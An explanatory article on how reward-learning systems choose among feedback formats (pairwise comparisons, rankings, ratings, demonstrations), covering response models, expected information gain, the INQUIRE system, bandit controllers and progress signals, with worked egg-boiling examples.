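# Automatic choice of feedback format in reward learning, and what it optimizes

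## Feedback formats, reward models and programs that choose the question

Reward learning is a set of methods for working out what people want from a machine by asking them to judge its behavior. Its main product is a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to predict how good a behavior or response is. Developers use reward models when nobody can write a scoring rule in advance, such as when they train a chatbot to answer helpfully or a simulated robot to move in a way people like.

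A labeler, the person who supplies the judgments, may pick the better of two answers, rank several answers, or rate each one out of five. The form of the question is its feedback format. Developers usually choose a format before they collect any feedback, but some research systems use a format controller, a program that decides which format to use next as the labeler's judgments come in. This can make labeling more efficient, since labels are expensive and take attention, and a learner gets more from some questions than from others. However, the program needs a number to guide its choices, and what the labeler has in mind is not a number. Most working format controllers come from robotics and simulation, so applying their lessons to language models often rests on argument alone.

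### How judgments reach behavior

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as a loop. The policy, meaning the system in training, produces behavior. A program turns samples of that behavior into questions, and a labeler answers them. The program adds the answers to a dataset and fits the reward model to it. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward, then trains the policy on the reward model's predictions. The loop repeats with the updated policy.

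The labelers' judgments therefore affect the policy only through the reward model. Labelers see a small sample of behavior, and the reward model extrapolates to the rest. If labelers preferred answers that happened to be long, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy will then learn to write long answers. A reward model is thus a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimize in place of what they want.

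### Four answers and three formats

Suppose someone asks a language model how long to boil an egg, and the model produces four answers. Answer A gives times for soft and hard eggs in two sentences. B gives only the right time for a hard egg. C gives the right time, but after four paragraphs on the history of breakfast. D gives the wrong time, forty minutes.

In a pairwise comparison, the labeler sees two of these answers, say A and B, and picks the better one, here A. In a ranking, the labeler sees all four and puts them in order: A, B, C, D. In a rating, the labeler scores each answer separately, for example giving A and B a 4, C a 3 and D a 1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

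To learn from any of these records, a program needs a response model: an assumed rule by which a labeler's values produce an answer in a given format. For pairs the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r_A$ for the reward, or underlying value, of answer A. The model then gives the probability that the labeler picks A over B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

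The parameter $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient, which expresses how reliably answers follow the labeler's values. At $\beta = 0$ the labeler tosses a coin; at a very large $\beta$ the labeler almost never picks the worse answer. With $\beta = 1$, $r_A = 2$ and $r_B = 1$, the labeler picks A about 73% of the time. Training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

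where $\beta$ has disappeared into the scale of the rewards. The loss is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the choice that the labeler made, so each training step pushes the two rewards apart in the direction of that choice.

For rankings, the Plackett-Luce model treats an order as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two:

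$$P(A \succ B \succ C \succ D) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}.$$

If the rewards are 2, 1, 0 and −1, the three factors are 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73. Their product gives the order a probability of 0.31, compared with 1 in 24 for a random shuffle. The loss is again the negative logarithm of this probability. With only two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

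Ratings allow a simpler treatment, regression. It takes the mark $s$ to be the reward plus some noise and penalizes the squared error, $L_{\text{rating}} = (r_A - s)^2$. That makes the step from 1 to 2 as big as the step from 4 to 5, which labelers may not intend. Ordinal regression drops the assumption. It places cut points $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3 < \zeta_4$ along the reward axis, with $\zeta_0 = -\infty$ and $\zeta_5 = +\infty$, and sets

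$$P(\text{mark} = k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - r_A) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - r_A).$$

With cut points at −3, −1, 1 and 3 and a reward of 2, answer A gets a 4 with probability 0.46, a 5 with 0.27 and a 3 with 0.22. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeler's mark, and training fits the cut points together with the rewards.

### What each format leaves out

A pairwise record contains only an order, so "A over B" and "A over D" look alike in the dataset, although A is slightly better than B and far better than D. Under Bradley-Terry with the rewards above, labelers would pick A over B 73% of the time and A over D 95% of the time, so a program can still infer the size of the gap from the rate of contrary answers. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a program can learn more from an unreliable labeler than from a perfectly reliable one, whose answers reveal only the order. The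 inference is sound only to the extent that the response model correctly describes why people give contrary answers.

Rankings also omit absolute quality, so four terrible answers can produce the same ranking as four excellent ones. Adding 10 to all four rewards leaves every Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce probability unchanged, because both formulas depend only on differences between rewards.

Interfaces handle ties differently. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a comparison with three possible outcomes, including a tie. Other systems offer an "incomparable" button and discard the question when a labeler presses it. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, allowed no ties, to discourage noncommittal answers. They then averaged the three most similar judgments on each pair and excluded from training the 22% of samples that came out at zero,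 so forcing a choice still gave them no usable data on near-ties.

Many interfaces now have labelers grade how much better the preferred answer is. The usual way to use these grades is to modify the Bradley-Terry loss, for example by requiring a gap of 3 between the rewards for "significantly better" and a gap of 1 for "slightly better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that these numbers are picked by hand and aren't based on any model of how a labeler arrives at "slightly better". They instead apply ordinal regression to the difference $r_A - r_B$, with cut points learned from the data, and predict the labeler's grade to within one level about 85% of the time. This method is useful for a format controller that forecasts labelers' answers, because the controller needs a probability for every possible answer and the modified losses don't provide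 them.

A ranking puts the whole set of answers in one consistent order. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons at once, but the rater has to read more and hold more in mind. Rankings don't record how strongly the rater prefers one answer to another or how good each answer is in absolute terms.

Only the ratings show that D is bad regardless of what it is compared with. But people use scales differently, and a coarse scale hides real preferences, as with the two 4s for A and B. Wang and colleagues could measure this because their labelers rated both responses to a prompt and then compared them. In 45.5% of the cases where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, there was still a consistent preference for one of them. Deriving preferences by subtracting ratings misses all of these.

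Wang and colleagues used the same data to train reward models on matched ratings and comparisons. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, regression on the helpfulness marks scored 93.0, plain Bradley-Terry 91.5, and Bradley-Terry with each pair weighted by strength of preference 92.7. These differences are small, and RewardBench only measures whether a model picks the better of two responses, so a model trained on ratings gets no credit for predicting absolute quality accurately.

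### Programs that pick the format

One way to automate the choice is to estimate in advance which format will produce the most useful answer. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed asking in the format with the highest information gain, which is the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the reward after an answer, computed under the learner's own response model. Another way is to try a format and measure the result. The controller requests a batch of labels, retrains the reward model, and tests it on held-out labeled examples. The improvement in the test result is the progress signal, which the controller uses as evidence that the reward model has got better.

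A controller that works by trial has to decide how long to keep trying formats that look poor. This is the problem that bandit algorithms address. A bandit repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the payoff of the option it picked; the name comes from the slot machine, the one-armed bandit. It never finds out what the other options would have paid. A common rule gives every format $f$ an upper confidence bound,

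$$\text{score}_f = m_f + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_f}},$$

and picks the format with the highest score. Here $m_f$ is the average payoff of the format so far, $n_f$ is the number of batches in that format, $t$ is the number of batches in all, and $c$ sets the weight on exploration. The second term is a bonus for ignorance. It shrinks as a format collects trials and grows slowly while the format sits unused.

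Take $c = 1$ and let the payoff be the gain in held-out accuracy, in percentage points. The controller first tries every format once and records gains of 0.5 for pairs, 0.6 for rankings and 0.2 for ratings. The next three rounds go like this:

| Round | Score of pairs | Score of rankings | Score of ratings | Pick | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 + 1.05 = 1.55 | 0.6 + 1.05 = 1.65 | 0.2 + 1.05 = 1.25 | Rankings | 0.2 |
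| 2 | 0.5 + 1.18 = 1.68 | 0.4 + 0.83 = 1.23 | 0.2 + 1.18 = 1.38 | Pairs | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 + 0.90 = 1.30 | 0.4 + 0.90 = 1.30 | 0.2 + 1.27 = 1.47 | Ratings | 0.1 |

In round 3 the controller asks for ratings although they have the worst average, because a single poor batch is weak evidence.

A bandit starts every project from nothing and spends labels on finding out what works. Meta-learning moves that expense to an earlier stage. The designer assembles many past or simulated reward-learning tasks and trains a selection policy on them. At each step the selection policy receives a description of the learner's state, such as the number of labels so far, the recent gains and the remaining uncertainty, and outputs a format. Over all the training tasks, the designer adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to maximize the average total payoff,

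$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\Big[\sum_t g_t\Big],$$

where $g_t$ is the gain after batch $t$. On a new task the trained policy can choose sensibly from the first question, provided that the new task resembles the old ones. If every training task used simulated labelers who never tire, the policy has had no occasion to learn what to do with a tired one.

Neither formula has a term for labeler intent, which is what the labeler wants the system to value. The person who put answer A first may have cared about accuracy, brevity, or the needs of someone who has never cooked, and might judge differently if the question were asked in another form. The controller receives only a number, 0.6 or 0.2. If the shorter answer usually happens to be the correct one in the held-out set, a format that quickly teaches the reward model to favor short answers will earn high payoffs, and the controller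 will choose it more often, whatever the labelers cared about. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy", since it stands in for how well the reward model will train a policy, and the reward model stands in for what people want. A format controller that maximizes gains in accuracy adds another layer of optimization, which may or may not serve the labeler.

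### What language-model developers do now

Early language-model projects collected judgments in different ways. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists one team that gathered rankings of groups of responses, another that gathered scores and then rankings, and a third that asked labelers to choose between two responses. Whatever the format, developers often then reduced the results to a chosen and a rejected response. According to Lambert, almost everyone still trains on such pairs and keeps ratings separately. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (August 2026) also finds that most large pipelines rely mainly on binary preferences.

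The survey also provides some evidence for the habit. In a large NVIDIA dataset, the direction of a single labeler's preference carried most of the information needed to predict the majority's preference, and scores added only a little. However, the analysis was predicting a choice between two responses, which favors the pairwise format.

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, documents its open Nemotron models more fully than most developers, and the documents show a mix of feedback formats. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs. About 40,000 came from a dataset with grades from −3 to 3, and another 10,000 from one whose labelers had also rated responses on five separate qualities. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text before giving its verdict, with a training objective that covers both preference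 rankings and helpfulness scores. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), such a model compares every pair of responses to a prompt. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), it compares each response with one fixed response from another company's model, and the developers average its scores on separate criteria instead of taking an overall score. These last changes concern the questions developers put to a reward model during training, not the questions they put to people. For both kinds of question, the documents present the format as an engineering decision, not one made by a controller.

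Automation is more advanced for choosing what to compare than for choosing the feedback format. *Active Reward Modeling* (ICML 2025) selects pairs of responses by estimating how much a label would change the reward model's parameters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also selects pairs, but uses a large language model instead of people to judge them. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to automatic format choice because it covers both ratings and rankings. However, it gives each format its own algorithm, which selects lists of answers to show following a plan fixed before any labels are collected. None of the three methods switches between formats. Closed laboratories may do so without publishing it; Lambert describes the collection of preference data as the most opaque part of training a modern language model.

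Kaufmann and colleagues treat the adaptive choice of format as a research direction. Their survey tabulates about twenty works on choosing questions within a format and gives a few paragraphs to choosing the format itself. They argue that this direction is worth pursuing because the most informative format depends on how reliable the labeler is, and fatigue can change that reliability mid-session. Three years later, the August 2026 survey still lists matching feedback form to task and labeling budget as underexplored.

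## Choosing the format that should reduce uncertainty most

A format controller has to estimate in advance how much each format would teach the learner. For this it needs a model of how people respond in each format, and a common unit for the estimates so that it can compare a ranking with a rating. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* offers a way to get both. It treats any feedback, even a shove or a press of the off switch, as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that people usually, but not always, choose options with high reward.

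### One response model for many formats

To describe a format in these terms, the designer specifies a set of options $\mathcal{C}$ and a grounding function $\psi$, which maps each option to a robot behavior. In a pairwise comparison, the options are the two behaviors being compared, and the grounding function leaves them unchanged. In a demonstration, the options are all the behaviors the person could have shown the robot. When someone can switch off the robot mid-task, the options are pressing the off button and leaving it alone. Pressing it maps to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone maps to the full path. A program can therefore interpret the button press as a comparison between those two paths.

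If the person's reward function is $r$, the probability of choosing option $c^*$ follows the Boltzmann formula:

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}.$$

With two options, the Boltzmann formula is the Bradley-Terry model, and Plackett-Luce applies it repeatedly to a shrinking set of options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan justify the formula by supposing we know only how far people's choices fall short of the best option on average. The Boltzmann formula is the distribution that matches this average without adding further assumptions. A larger shortfall means a lower $\beta$.

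Because every answer has a probability under the same reward function, a learner can combine answers in different formats by multiplying their probabilities. Each format may have its own rationality coefficient. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops this way.

Ratings fit the Boltzmann formula less easily. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* describes a rating as a choice among the marks on a scale, and maps every mark to the behavior the labeler saw. Every mark then has the same reward, so the formula would make them all equally likely and a rating would carry no information. A controller that includes ratings needs an extra rule to link marks to rewards, such as the cut points of ordinal regression.

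### Expected information gain

The learner holds a belief $b$, which gives a probability to every reward function it considers possible. After an answer, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the reward functions that predicted the answer well. For format $i$, the information gain is

$$IG_i = \mathbb{E}_{r,\,c}\left[\log_2 \frac{P_i(c \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} b(r')\,P_i(c \mid r')}\right],$$

and the controller uses the format with the largest value. The average runs over reward functions $r$ from the learner's belief and answers $c$ from its response model. The numerator is the probability of an answer if $r$ is correct. The denominator is the probability that the learner gave to that answer beforehand. If all the reward functions predict the answer equally well, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the question is worthless. The unit is the bit, and a gain of one bit is equivalent to ruling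 out half of a set of equally likely possibilities.

The same quantity has a second form:

$$IG_i = H(c) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(c \mid r)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the labeler will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the labeler's values, because the labeler finds the question hard.

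*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows why the second term matters. In its example, a household robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second is equally likely. An older method, volume removal, favors questions whose answers the robot can't predict. Under this method, the robot would ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 meters per second, which splits the range in half but which nobody could answer reliably. The paper also proves that showing the same movement twice is an optimal question under volume removal. Under information gain, that question gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A question gives nearly 1 bit if it divides the possible reward functions into two equal groups that each predict a different answer with near certainty.

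They tested this with 15 people in two simulations, a driving task and an object-tossing task, and with 12 people using a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 30 pairwise questions, half from each method. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings, and in the simulations they preferred the behavior the robot learned from those questions. This is good evidence that the formula picks better pairs for real people, but weaker evidence that it can pick between formats, which the study didn't try. The robot also uses its response model to estimate how easy a question is, and Bıyık and colleagues name that model's accuracy as the main limit of their approach.

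### How many bits a format is worth

The number of possible answers limits how much information a format can yield. A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so it yields at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. A ranking of four items has 24 possible orders and yields at most 4.6 bits, and a five-point rating yields at most 2.3 bits. A format reaches its limit only if all its answers seem equally likely beforehand and the labeler answers without noise.

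The four answers about boiling an egg show how far below the ceiling a real estimate can fall. Suppose the learner is sure that C is worth 0 and D is worth −1, but is unsure which of two reward functions gives the values of A and B. If the labeler likes fuller answers, A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. If the labeler likes shorter ones, A is worth 1 and B is worth 2. The two reward functions are equally likely, and $\beta = 1$.

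If the controller asks for a comparison of A and B, the labeler picks A with probability 0.73 under one reward function and 0.27 under the other. Overall the learner expects either answer with probability one half, so $H(c) = 1$. The labeler's own unpredictability is 0.84 bits in both cases, which leaves a gain of 0.16. The same calculation for the other formats, using Plackett-Luce for the ranking and ordinal regression with the earlier cut points for the rating, gives these results:

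| Question | Possible answers | Ceiling (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare A and B | 2 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Rank A, B, C and D | 24 | 4.6 | 0.18 |
| Rate A from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 0.05 |

The ranking is only slightly more informative than the comparison, because much of what it records is about C and D, which the learner is already certain about. If the ranking takes the labeler even a fifth longer, the comparison yields more information per minute. The rating is the least informative, since A could easily get a 3 or a 4 under either reward function.

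These figures depend heavily on how reliable the designer assumes the labeler to be. In a comparison like this one, where both answers seem equally likely beforehand and the labeler answers correctly with probability $p$, the gain is

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A comparison gives 0.28 bits of information if the labeler is correct 80% of the time, and 0.71 bits at 95%. In the egg example, those rates correspond to a $\beta$ of 1.4 and 2.9. A designer who sets $\beta$ to 1.4 for comparisons but leaves it at 1 for rankings therefore clearly favors comparisons, even though the labeler and the questions have not changed. If the rationality coefficient is wrong, the controller can pick the wrong format.

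### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon, Milli and Dragan tested automatic choice between demonstrations and comparisons in a small simulation. A robot moved across grids of 25 by 25 colored squares, and the true reward was a weighted sum of three color values. At each of ten steps, a program decided which kind of feedback to request. On average across 50 different true rewards, demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. On grids that the learner hadn't trained on, mixing the two led to smaller losses of true reward than demonstrations alone, and reached those smaller losses in fewer steps than comparisons alone.

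The simulated person in this experiment never made a mistake, so each answer eliminated the reward functions that contradicted it. Instead of using the information-gain formula, the program chose the format that should leave the fewest reward functions. It scored demonstrations by the average number remaining but comparisons by the worst case, which put comparisons at a disadvantage. The result supports the order when the person makes no mistakes, but doesn't show how clumsy demonstrations would change it.

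In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) give a more general argument for the same order, demonstrations before comparisons. A demonstration that the robot passively receives carries the same information whenever it arrives, but a robot that already has it can choose more informative comparisons. They conclude that starting with demonstrations is at least as informative as ending with them. The argument has a gap in practice because their robot chooses one question at a time, which they acknowledge doesn't guarantee a near-optimal sequence when later questions depend on earlier answers.

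Their results also show that more demonstrations aren't always better. In a simulated robot-arm task, starting with three demonstrations led to slower learning than starting with one. They write that this is likely because good demonstrations are hard to give in that task, and poor ones made the learner too sure of a wrong starting point. This happened even though they had set $\beta$ to just 0.02 for demonstrations, compared with 1 for comparisons.

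### INQUIRE, step by step

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, describe their system as the first to compute information gain in a common form across several types of feedback and to choose among them. It can request a demonstration, a preference between two trajectories (paths of motion), a correction to a trajectory, or a binary verdict on whether one trajectory is good. For each question, the system goes through the same steps:

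1. It represents its belief as a sample of weight vectors. Each vector $\omega$ gives a weight to every feature of the behavior, such as speed or distance from a target, and the reward of a trajectory $t$ is the weighted sum $\phi(t)\cdot\omega$.
2. It generates a set of random trajectories from the robot's current position.
3. For each type of feedback, it lists the questions it could build from these trajectories, along with the possible answers. Each answer divides the relevant trajectories into an accepted set $c^+$ and a rejected set $c^-$. A demonstration, for example, accepts one trajectory and rejects all the others in the sample.
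4. It computes the probability of each answer under each weight vector.
5. It finds the question with the highest information gain within each type, adjusts the gain for the cost of that type, and asks the question with the highest result.
6. It refits the weight vectors to all the feedback so far.

The response model in the fourth step is a version of the Boltzmann formula:

$$P(c \mid \omega) = \frac{\sum_{t \in c^+} e^{\beta\,\phi(t)\cdot\omega}}{\sum_{t \in c^+ \cup\, c^-} e^{\beta\,\phi(t)\cdot\omega}}, \qquad \beta = 20.$$

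Fitzgerald and colleagues found the $\beta$ value of 20 by trial and used it for all four feedback types. In one of their test domains, where rewards run from −1 to 1, this value means that the learner predicts a person will pick the better of two options 95% of the time when their rewards differ by only 0.15.

INQUIRE's score for corrections isn't strictly an information gain, so it isn't quite in the same unit as the scores for other formats. The published formula compares each possible correction with the robot's original trajectory, one at a time, and the resulting probabilities needn't add up to 1 over all the corrections a person could make. Callaghan (2023), *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, is a thesis by one of INQUIRE's developers. The model in its second project divides by the sum over all possible corrections, so the probabilities do add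 up to 1.

### What a question costs

INQUIRE uses hand-set costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a binary verdict. It multiplies each type's information gain by $1/\log(\text{cost})$. With natural logarithms, the four multipliers are 0.33, 0.37, 0.43 and 0.62. A demonstration has four times the cost of a verdict, but the verdict's multiplier is only about 1.9 times as large.

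This can reverse a decision. Suppose a demonstration is expected to yield 1 bit of information and a verdict 0.4 bits. The verdict yields more per unit of cost (0.08 bits against 0.05), but with INQUIRE's weights the demonstration scores higher (0.33 against 0.25), so the system requests the demonstration.

The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of cost. If 20 and 5 are minutes, converting them to 1,200 and 300 seconds cuts the ratio between the multipliers from 1.9 to 1.2, so the labeler's time would affect the choice even less. A cost of 1 would cause division by zero.

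Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost from the information gain instead. The designer must then decide explicitly how many bits a minute of someone's effort is worth, though this is an awkward choice. Subtraction also provides a stopping rule, since the robot should stop asking once even its best question has a negative value. INQUIRE's rule has no such stopping point, because any question with a positive gain keeps a positive score. Other designs add more terms. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), for example, includes the chance that the person will answer in the requested format.

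### How INQUIRE performed

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested the system in four simulated domains. In the simplest, the learner had to recover a hidden vector of eight weights. The others were a control problem with eight weights, a lunar lander with four, and a robot learning where to put the next topping on a pizza, also with four. For each of these three, they ran one version in which each question started from a new state and another in which every question started from the same state. Each test consisted of ten runs of 20 questions, according to Callaghan.

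The INQUIRE paper compares its method with learners that use only one type of feedback, and with DemPref, the method from the 2020 paper by Bıyık and colleagues, which takes demonstrations first and then asks for preferences. On average across the domains, INQUIRE came closest to the true weights and led to the best task performance by the robot. Its lead was clearest when the starting state never changed. A second demonstration from the same state mostly repeats the first, so it helps to be able to switch to another type of feedback.

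The comparison with DemPref doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the format, because DemPref used the formats in a fixed order and also chose its preference questions by volume removal. The preference-only learner is a cleaner baseline because it chose its questions by information gain, as INQUIRE did.

When all feedback types had the same cost, INQUIRE varied its requests less than one might expect. In three domains it requested one demonstration and then almost only preferences, though it alternated between types somewhat in the lunar lander. In the weight-recovery domain, where demonstrations weren't available, it asked for corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions and then for preferences. With cost weights applied, it asked for many more binary verdicts, at the start in the control problem, in the middle in the weight-recovery domain, and throughout in the lunar lander.

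With these weights, INQUIRE also had the best average balance of accuracy against user effort. However, the designers had picked the effort weights as examples and used the same weights in the final score. The result shows that the controller responds sensibly to the weights it is given, but it can't show that they reflect how much effort the questions take a person.

The simulated teacher never picked the worse option, and it approved any trajectory whose true reward was in the top quarter. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that real people make different mistakes in different formats. A flawed demonstration may still be roughly right, but a mistaken verdict gives the learner the opposite of what the person meant. They suggest giving each format its own $\beta$. That could change some of the choices above, because verdicts were chosen for the little effort they take, and they would score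 lower if the learner assumed a higher error rate for them.

Callaghan's second project compared different ways for a learner to represent rewards, using simulations and an in-person study. Both the learning and the choice of feedback types in the study largely resembled the simulations. In the simulations, learners that could represent the exact feature values a teacher wanted tended to request a wider range of feedback types than learners that could only weigh features against each other. The choice of format therefore depends partly on which reward functions the learner can consider.

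None of these experiments used a language model. The formulas would apply to one, but INQUIRE's belief covers at most eight weights on features that its designers chose by hand. A language-model developer would have to approximate the uncertainty of a neural network with a vast number of parameters. It is an open question whether the resulting estimates would still rank the formats correctly.

### Confidence at a price

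Later work still aims to reduce uncertainty, but changes what the learner starts from or how it averages. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, direct a robot's preference questions at the features it has identified as unresolved, and tell the person which features to attend to. In simulation, the targeting alone beat the standard method by up to 30.8% with few questions. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the feedback with the best worst-case gain instead of the best average gain, which protects the learner against unlucky answers.

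Controllers like INQUIRE maximize the learner's expected confidence under its own response model, weighed against human effort. The designer supplies the belief, the response model and the weight on effort, and the labeler influences the forecast only through earlier answers. Expected information gain can't be negative, so under the learner's model, no question lowers its expected certainty.

A labeler who answers by some other rule can make the learner confident and wrong. Suppose the labeler in the egg example values fuller answers but is tired and picks whichever text is quicker to read. Five comparisons of A and B would produce five votes for B. With $\beta = 1$, the learner would then assign 99% probability to the labeler preferring short answers, and all five questions would be successes by the controller's measure.

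## Choosing the format by measured progress

A format controller can also work without a forecast, by trying a format and checking whether the reward model improves. A good check might detect a tired labeler who votes for whichever text is quicker to read, because those votes would make the reward model worse. But the controller's choice of format depends on which check it uses, and the checks researchers have proposed can give conflicting results for the same batch of labels.

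### The loop

The controller repeats five steps:

1. It picks a format $f$, and a program builds a batch of questions in that format.
2. Labelers answer, and training on their answers changes the reward model's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$.
3. A program compares the two versions of the model and computes the progress signal.
4. The controller credits the signal to format $f$, often after dividing it by the cost of the batch.
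5. It picks the next format, usually one with a good record but sometimes one it has rarely tried.

The controller doesn't have to predict how people will answer, although the training loss still contains a response model.

The records in step 4 go out of date. What the model learns from a batch of comparisons depends on what it has already learned, so the benefit of a format changes during the project. The upper-confidence rule from the worked example averages a format's benefit over the whole history. A format that helped a lot in the first week therefore keeps a good score for some time after it has stopped being useful.

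### What counts as progress

In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) worked out many of the possible signals for the related problem of choosing which task a neural network should practice next. The table adapts the main ones to feedback formats and adds two others. $L(B,\theta)$ is the average loss on a batch $B$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \Vert Q) = \sum P \log (P/Q)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are the same and grows as $Q$ gives lower probability to outcomes that are common under $P$.

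| Signal | Formula | Extra labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in training loss | $L(B,\theta) - L(B,\theta')$ | None |
| Fall in loss on a fresh batch $B'$ in the same format | $L(B',\theta) - L(B',\theta')$ | A second batch |
| Gain on a held-out set $H$ | $\mathrm{Acc}(H,\theta') - \mathrm{Acc}(H,\theta)$ | The held-out set |
| Change in predictions | Average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\theta'} \Vert P_{\theta})$ over unlabeled questions | None |
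| Growth in complexity | Increase in the divergence between the model's distribution over weights and a reference distribution | None |
| Remaining misfit | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{labels} \Vert \text{predictions under } \theta')$ | None |

The fall in training loss takes the least computation to measure, but each format has its own loss, and the losses have different scales. Suppose the reward model starts by valuing the four answers about boiling an egg equally, and ends up valuing them at 2, 1, 0 and −1. Its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 on the comparison of A and B, a gain of 0.38, and from 3.18 to 1.16 on the full ranking, a gain of 2.02. The change in the model is the same in both cases, but the measured progress is about five times as large for the ranking.

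Noise is a bigger problem. Training on a batch lowers the loss on that batch almost regardless of whether the labels are any good, and Graves and colleagues derive the size of the effect. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on one example, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and let $\alpha$ be the size of the training step. To a first approximation, the expected signal is

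$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(B,\theta) - L(B,\theta')\big] = \alpha\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[g]\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big\|g - \mathbb{E}[g]\big\|^2.$$

The first term is the true progress on the task. The second is the variance of the gradient, which is large when the gradients from different examples point in different directions. If two formats produce equal true progress, the controller favors the noisier one. In an extreme case, labelers choose between A and B by tossing a coin. If the model starts out indifferent, every label has a gradient of size 0.5 in one direction or the other. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each step lowers the loss on its own label by about 0.025, so the signal is positive every time even though the labels contain no information about which option is better.

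Testing on a fresh batch in the same format removes this bias but needs twice as many labels. The program can avoid the extra labels by saving both versions of the model and scoring them on the next batch in that format, if it collects one anyway. However, a fresh batch only protects against random error. Labelers who always vote for the shorter text, for example, will do so in the second batch too.

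A held-out set lets developers test every format on the same data, but the measured gains are noisy. Suppose a new batch of labels changes the model's predictions on 5% of 500 held-out comparisons. The standard error of the gain is then about $\sqrt{0.05/500}$, or one percentage point. The gains in the earlier bandit example were between 0.1 and 0.6 points. For a gain of 0.3 points to be two standard errors above zero, the developers would need about 22,000 held-out comparisons, more than a quarter of the number of pairs used to train the Nemotron-Cascade reward model.

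Measuring the change in predictions requires no labels beyond those in the batch, but it counts movement in any direction as progress. If one batch moves the probability of preferring A to B from 73% to 27%, the divergence is 0.46. If the next batch moves it back, the controller records another 0.46, even though the prediction is back where it began. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Turn-level Spoken Language Understanding with Weak Supervision* (2019) uses a related signal, "self reward gain", which also compares the model's predictions before and after training on a batch.

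Growth in complexity is based on the idea that a model should store more in its weights only if this lets it describe the data more briefly. If training on a batch makes the weights more complex, the batch probably contained a pattern worth learning. Measuring this growth requires a model that keeps a probability distribution over its weights, which standard reward models don't.

Remaining misfit doesn't measure progress, because it is computed only after training. It can be large because the model still has much to learn from the labels, or because the labels are too noisy to learn. It can be small because the model has just learned the labels, or because it could already predict them before training.

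### What curriculum learning found

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) traces the idea of rewarding a learner for its own progress to work by Schmidhuber in 1991. The 2017 paper contrasts this with practicing the tasks on which the learner falls furthest below a preset baseline. Rewarding progress works better when a task is beyond the learner for now, because the baseline rule would keep returning to it.

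Graves and colleagues used a bandit algorithm called Exp3.S to follow payoffs that change over time. It gives each option a weight $w$. A small fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, it picks uniformly at random. Otherwise, it picks each option with probability proportional to $e^w$.

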